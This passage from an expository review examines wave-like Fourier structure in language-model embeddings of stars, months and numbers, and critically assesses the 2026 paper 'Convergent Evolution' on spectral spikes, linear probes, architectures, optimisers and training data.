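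In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the first four components mostly contain degree 1, the next four contain degree 2, and degree 3 follows. Degree 1 takes four components instead of three because the first one also separates stars from constellations. The similarity to the true positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Five of the seven models had the same order of degrees.

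The evidence that word co-occurrence produced this arrangement of stars is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which nearby objects occurred together significantly more often. Embeddings from these books had a similarity of 0.55 for degree 1, against 0.22 by chance, and only 0.39 against 0.27 for degree 2. This match is weaker evidence because the books were chosen by a closely related criterion. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would give a match as good as Mistral's. Mistral may have been trained on that much, but it may also have learned the positions from tables of coordinates. Any smooth dependence on position in the sky would give harmonics in order of degree, just as any smooth dependence on time gives phantom oscillations in order of frequency.

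### Origin and use

A sinusoid in a PCA plot may come from PCA itself or from a symmetry in the data, and the network may also compute with it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

PCA doesn't change the distances between vectors, so it can't bring December close to January. A closed circle of months is visible in the distances without PCA. Ripples in an open curve are weaker evidence, because nearly any smooth sequence has them. A stronger claim would require comparing them with a random walk or smoothed noise of the same length, or finding an independent measurement that changes at the same point, as Carroll and colleagues did.

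The claim about symmetry concerns training. Karkada and colleagues could test it directly on word embeddings because they could edit the table the embeddings come from. A similar test for a language model would be to train one on text in which seasonal words no longer follow the calendar and see whether the months still form a circle.

To show that a trained network uses a wave, researchers have to intervene on the wave, as Engels and colleagues did with the circles for weekdays and months. Their result is compatible with the circles originating in data statistics. The circle for months reflects a symmetry in the co-occurrence table, which stays the same when every month moves forward by the same amount. On the circle, this move is the rotation that date arithmetic needs, so the statistics of text provide a representation that later layers can learn to use.

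A network can also compute with waves that don't come from co-occurrence. In the full table for modular addition, every number appears equally often with every other number and with every answer, so the waves in networks trained on it must come from learning the task.

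## 2026: a Fourier spike without a usable feature

The waves in a model's number embeddings can come from how often people write each number, a simpler origin than co-occurrence. In *Convergent Evolution*, released in April 2026, Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in 10 billion tokens of web text and took the DFT of the counts, without using a model. The spectrum has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because round numbers are more common. Earlier researchers had found the same periods in the embeddings of language models.

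Fu and colleagues also found these spikes in every trained system they examined. These were transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. OLMo 2 32B may be an exception, since Kadlčík and colleagues had found little wave-like structure in its embeddings. Still, spikes this widespread might reflect only how often people use round numbers.

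They therefore tested whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. They call the shared spikes "spectral convergence" and the readable remainders "geometric convergence".

For each period $T$, they trained the probe to predict the remainder after division by $T$ on nine tenths of the numbers and tested it on the rest. Guessing is right half the time for $T=2$ but only a tenth of the time for $T=10$, so they scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

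$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

Kappa is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. For last digits ($T=10$), a kappa of 85% means the probe is right 87% of the time.

### Why power is not enough

Take the numbers 0 to $N-1$, where $T$ divides $N$, and sort their embeddings $e(n)$ into $T$ classes by remainder. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Averaging over a class cancels every wave except those that repeat after $T$ steps, which are the harmonics of period $T$. The spread of the class averages therefore depends only on the power of the harmonics:

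$$\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}P\!\left[\frac{\ell N}{T}\right],$$

where $P[k]$ is the power at frequency $k$, summed over the columns of the embedding table.

The theorem in *Convergent Evolution* has two parts. The first is that a linear probe can separate the classes completely only if there is power at the harmonics, because without it all the class averages coincide. Fu and colleagues describe this as a proof that no linear probe can beat chance without that power, which isn't quite right. The sequence (−1, 1, −1, 1, 2, −2) has no power at period 2, but the rule "negative means even" is correct for four of its six positions, numbering them from 0.

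The second part is that power at the harmonics is not sufficient, however large it is. The proof uses embeddings with a single column,

$$e(n)=A\,r+B\,m,$$

where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ is the number of the block, so for $T=10$ the number 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$. With $A=1$ and $B=10$, $e(n)$ is just $n$, the plain number line. For the numbers 0 to 999, the averages of the ten last-digit classes run from 495 to 504, so they differ, and there must be power at period 10 or its harmonics. But a linear probe can only cut the line into at most ten intervals and give each one a single answer. Every run of ten consecutive numbers contains each last digit once, so the probe gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

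The plain number line has power at period 10 but no spike there, because its spectrum falls smoothly. In this family of embeddings, the amplitude at period 10 is $10A/B$ times the level of the neighbouring frequencies, and this ratio is exactly 1 for the number line. Fu and colleagues plot an example with $A=5$ and $B=31$, which has a spike 1.6 times as high as the neighbouring frequencies. Its classes still overlap along the line, and a linear probe can't get more than 11% of the last digits right.

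#### Scatter within each class

The probe fails because numbers with the same last digit are so spread out. On the number line, the class averages have a variance of 8.25, while the numbers within each class have a variance of 83,325. Putting the last digit $r$ in one column and the rest of the number, $10m$, in another lets a probe read the last digit perfectly, yet leaves the summed spectrum unchanged apart from the overall average. The spectrum adds up the power in all columns, so it doesn't show whether the periodic signal lies in the same direction as the variation within each class.

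Fu and colleagues measure this with the best ratio that any direction $v$ can achieve,

$$\max_v\frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v},$$

where the matrix $S_B$ describes the spread of the class averages in every direction and $S_W$ the scatter within the classes. They compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but its best ratio was about a hundred times smaller.

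However, the theorem only loosely explains the probe results. These embeddings have 1,024 columns for 1,000 numbers, and with that many columns, some linear rule can almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are random. The theorem is about whether such a rule exists, while the experiments test whether a rule learned on 900 numbers works for the other 100.

### Architecture and optimiser

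To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. Besides the transformer and the LSTM, they used Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer recurrent designs. They also compared two optimisers, AdamW, which is the usual choice, and the newer Muon. All the models had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the kappas for last digits differed widely:

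| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0% |

Two older word-embedding methods, PPMI and word2vec, reached 27.1% and 29.3% on the same text.

The paper's most prominent comparison is between the transformer's 85% and the LSTM's chance-level result, but the two models were trained with different optimisers. With AdamW for both, the transformer reaches 72%, so the gap is still very large. Neither optimiser was better for every architecture.

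The LSTM's failure isn't due to recurrence itself, since the other two recurrent models did well. Cutting it from 12 layers to four made no difference, but adding residual connections raised kappa to 39% for last digits and 85% for odd versus even. They also made the scatter within classes more even, reducing the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue from 8,569 to 1,048. The original LSTM may have learned less about language than the transformer. It had 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, while the transformer had 189 million, and deep networks without residual connections are hard to train. Comparing models that predict text equally well would help to settle this.

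### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and Muon and changed only what the model could learn from the text. In one set of runs, they blocked attention between segments of text so that each segment contained only a few numbers. In another, they cut the text into short windows. In others, they replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from elsewhere, or drew every number at random according to its overall frequency.

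| Change | Kappa for last digits |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7% |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% |
| Every number drawn at random | about 0% |

The spikes hardly changed in any of these runs, so frequency alone is enough to produce them. Readable remainders, however, require information about context. A model with only the surrounding words or only the other numbers still does better than chance, so each supplies some of that information. This fits the account of Karkada and colleagues, in which co-occurrence determines where a word lies in the embedding space.

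How often each number appears in text may affect its embedding through the output, because these models use the same vectors to represent input numbers and to compute logits, and common numbers need higher logits. If so, the spike helps the model predict which numbers people write, but it doesn't provide remainders.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the transformers on addition. The one trained on normal text learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. The researchers suggest that readable remainders could help with arithmetic. But training on random numbers also prevents a model from learning which numbers are large and which are close together, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of remainders.

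### Learning from addition alone

Models can also develop readable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, where each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. With both optimisers, the embeddings developed sharp Fourier spikes, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

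The results differed for sums up to 999, where every number is a single token. There are only about 500,000 such sums, and each appeared roughly a thousand times in training. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, one random start led to grokking and the other never generalised. The probes stayed near chance throughout. These sums never wrap around, so they are equally correct modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111, and nothing in the task favours the divisors of 1,000.

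The two tasks differ in size as well as in tokens, so Fu and colleagues also trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model developed the usual spikes and readable remainders with three-digit tokens, but neither with a single token for most numbers. This is a fairer test, but the second tokenizer requires up to a million number embeddings, each of which gets far less training.

#### Other number bases

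Another experiment used six-digit addition with numbers written in different bases. In base 10, the probes were perfect modulo 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they were perfect modulo 3, 5 and 15. The periods therefore depend on the base. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. Since 16 is a power of 2, addition modulo 16 doesn't split this way.

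This explanation accounts for the successes better than the failure. Whether a number is odd or even still follows a simple rule in base 16, so the model could have learned it. Arbitrary frequencies also don't rule out a Fourier algorithm, since networks that add modulo 113 have them too. A probe for small divisors would not detect such an algorithm.

### The criticism of earlier studies

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues write that several studies concluded from Fourier spectra that models had learned modular structure, and they call this inference unreliable. They cite Nanda and colleagues and the 2024 paper on GPT-2-XL by Zhou and colleagues. They are partly criticizing their own work, because Zhou and all three coauthors of the 2024 paper also worked on *Convergent Evolution*.

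It is right about the inference but unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who presented their spectra as suggestive and then tested the circuit with ablations. In one ablation, they kept only the parts of 433 neurons' activations that followed waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%. They had also already seen a spike with no function, the sixth in their network's embedding.

The theorem doesn't apply to their network either. Its modulus, 113, is prime, so the numbers can't be sorted into equal classes by a smaller remainder. The only possible classes contain one number each, so there is no scatter within a class to hide the signal. Uneven frequencies also couldn't explain the spikes, because every number is equally common in the addition table.

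Zhou and colleagues also backed up their spectra with ablations. *Convergent Evolution* reports kappas of at least 98% for GPT-2-XL's remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The other seven pretrained models in that test, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, did about as well. So Fourier spikes without readable remainders occur mainly in small models trained under special conditions, not in the models that most earlier studies examined.

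The criticism matters more for studies that rely on a spectrum alone, especially if some items appear more often than others in the data. For number embeddings, the token frequencies are an easy baseline. A researcher can compute the DFT of these frequencies without training anything and check whether the model's embeddings have any structure beyond what it shows.

### What the probes leave open

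A linear probe can miss information that is present. In the transformer trained with Muon, linear probes reached a kappa of 85.4% for last digits but only 63.5% for remainders modulo 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder. Converting the last-digit probe's answers to remainders would give a kappa of at least 84%. A linear probe for remainders has to treat the last digits 3 and 8, for example, as one class even if they lie far apart.

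Kappa can also make a probe look more informative than it is. For remainders modulo 4, the same model scored 34.9%, which Fu and colleagues call nontrivial. But a probe that only told odd from even as accurately as theirs did, and then guessed between the two possible remainders, would score 32%.

A similar problem affects their test on numbers up to 999,999. They read the remainder from the last token of each number and describe this as a harder test because the model must combine information from several tokens. But if the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, the last token of a six-digit number already determines its remainder modulo 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. Remainders modulo 7 require the earlier digits too, and all seven models were at or near chance on them.

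Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a long sequence. In six open models, a linear probe could read the running count at every depth they tested. When they changed the count along the probe's direction at the last token, the models' answers stayed the same in nearly every case. Replacing the whole last-layer vector with one from another prompt did make the models produce the first token of that prompt's answer, so the vector contained what the model needed, but the probe's direction was the wrong part of it. In three of the models, shifting the count in the middle layers at the items' positions did change the answer.

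*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) combines probes with interventions in a Llama model. Its probes predict the sine and cosine of the sum $a+b$ for every period up to 150. Clear waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 first appear around layer 15, where the interventions also indicate that the model starts to compute the sum. This match makes it more plausible that the waves are part of the calculation, but it doesn't show what each wave contributes.

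As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the training runs in *Convergent Evolution*. A replication could usefully also remove the period-10 waves from the embeddings of both the transformer and the LSTM. If the LSTM's spike reflects only how common each number is, removing it should make the LSTM worse at predicting how often numbers occur, but no worse at choosing the right number for a particular context.
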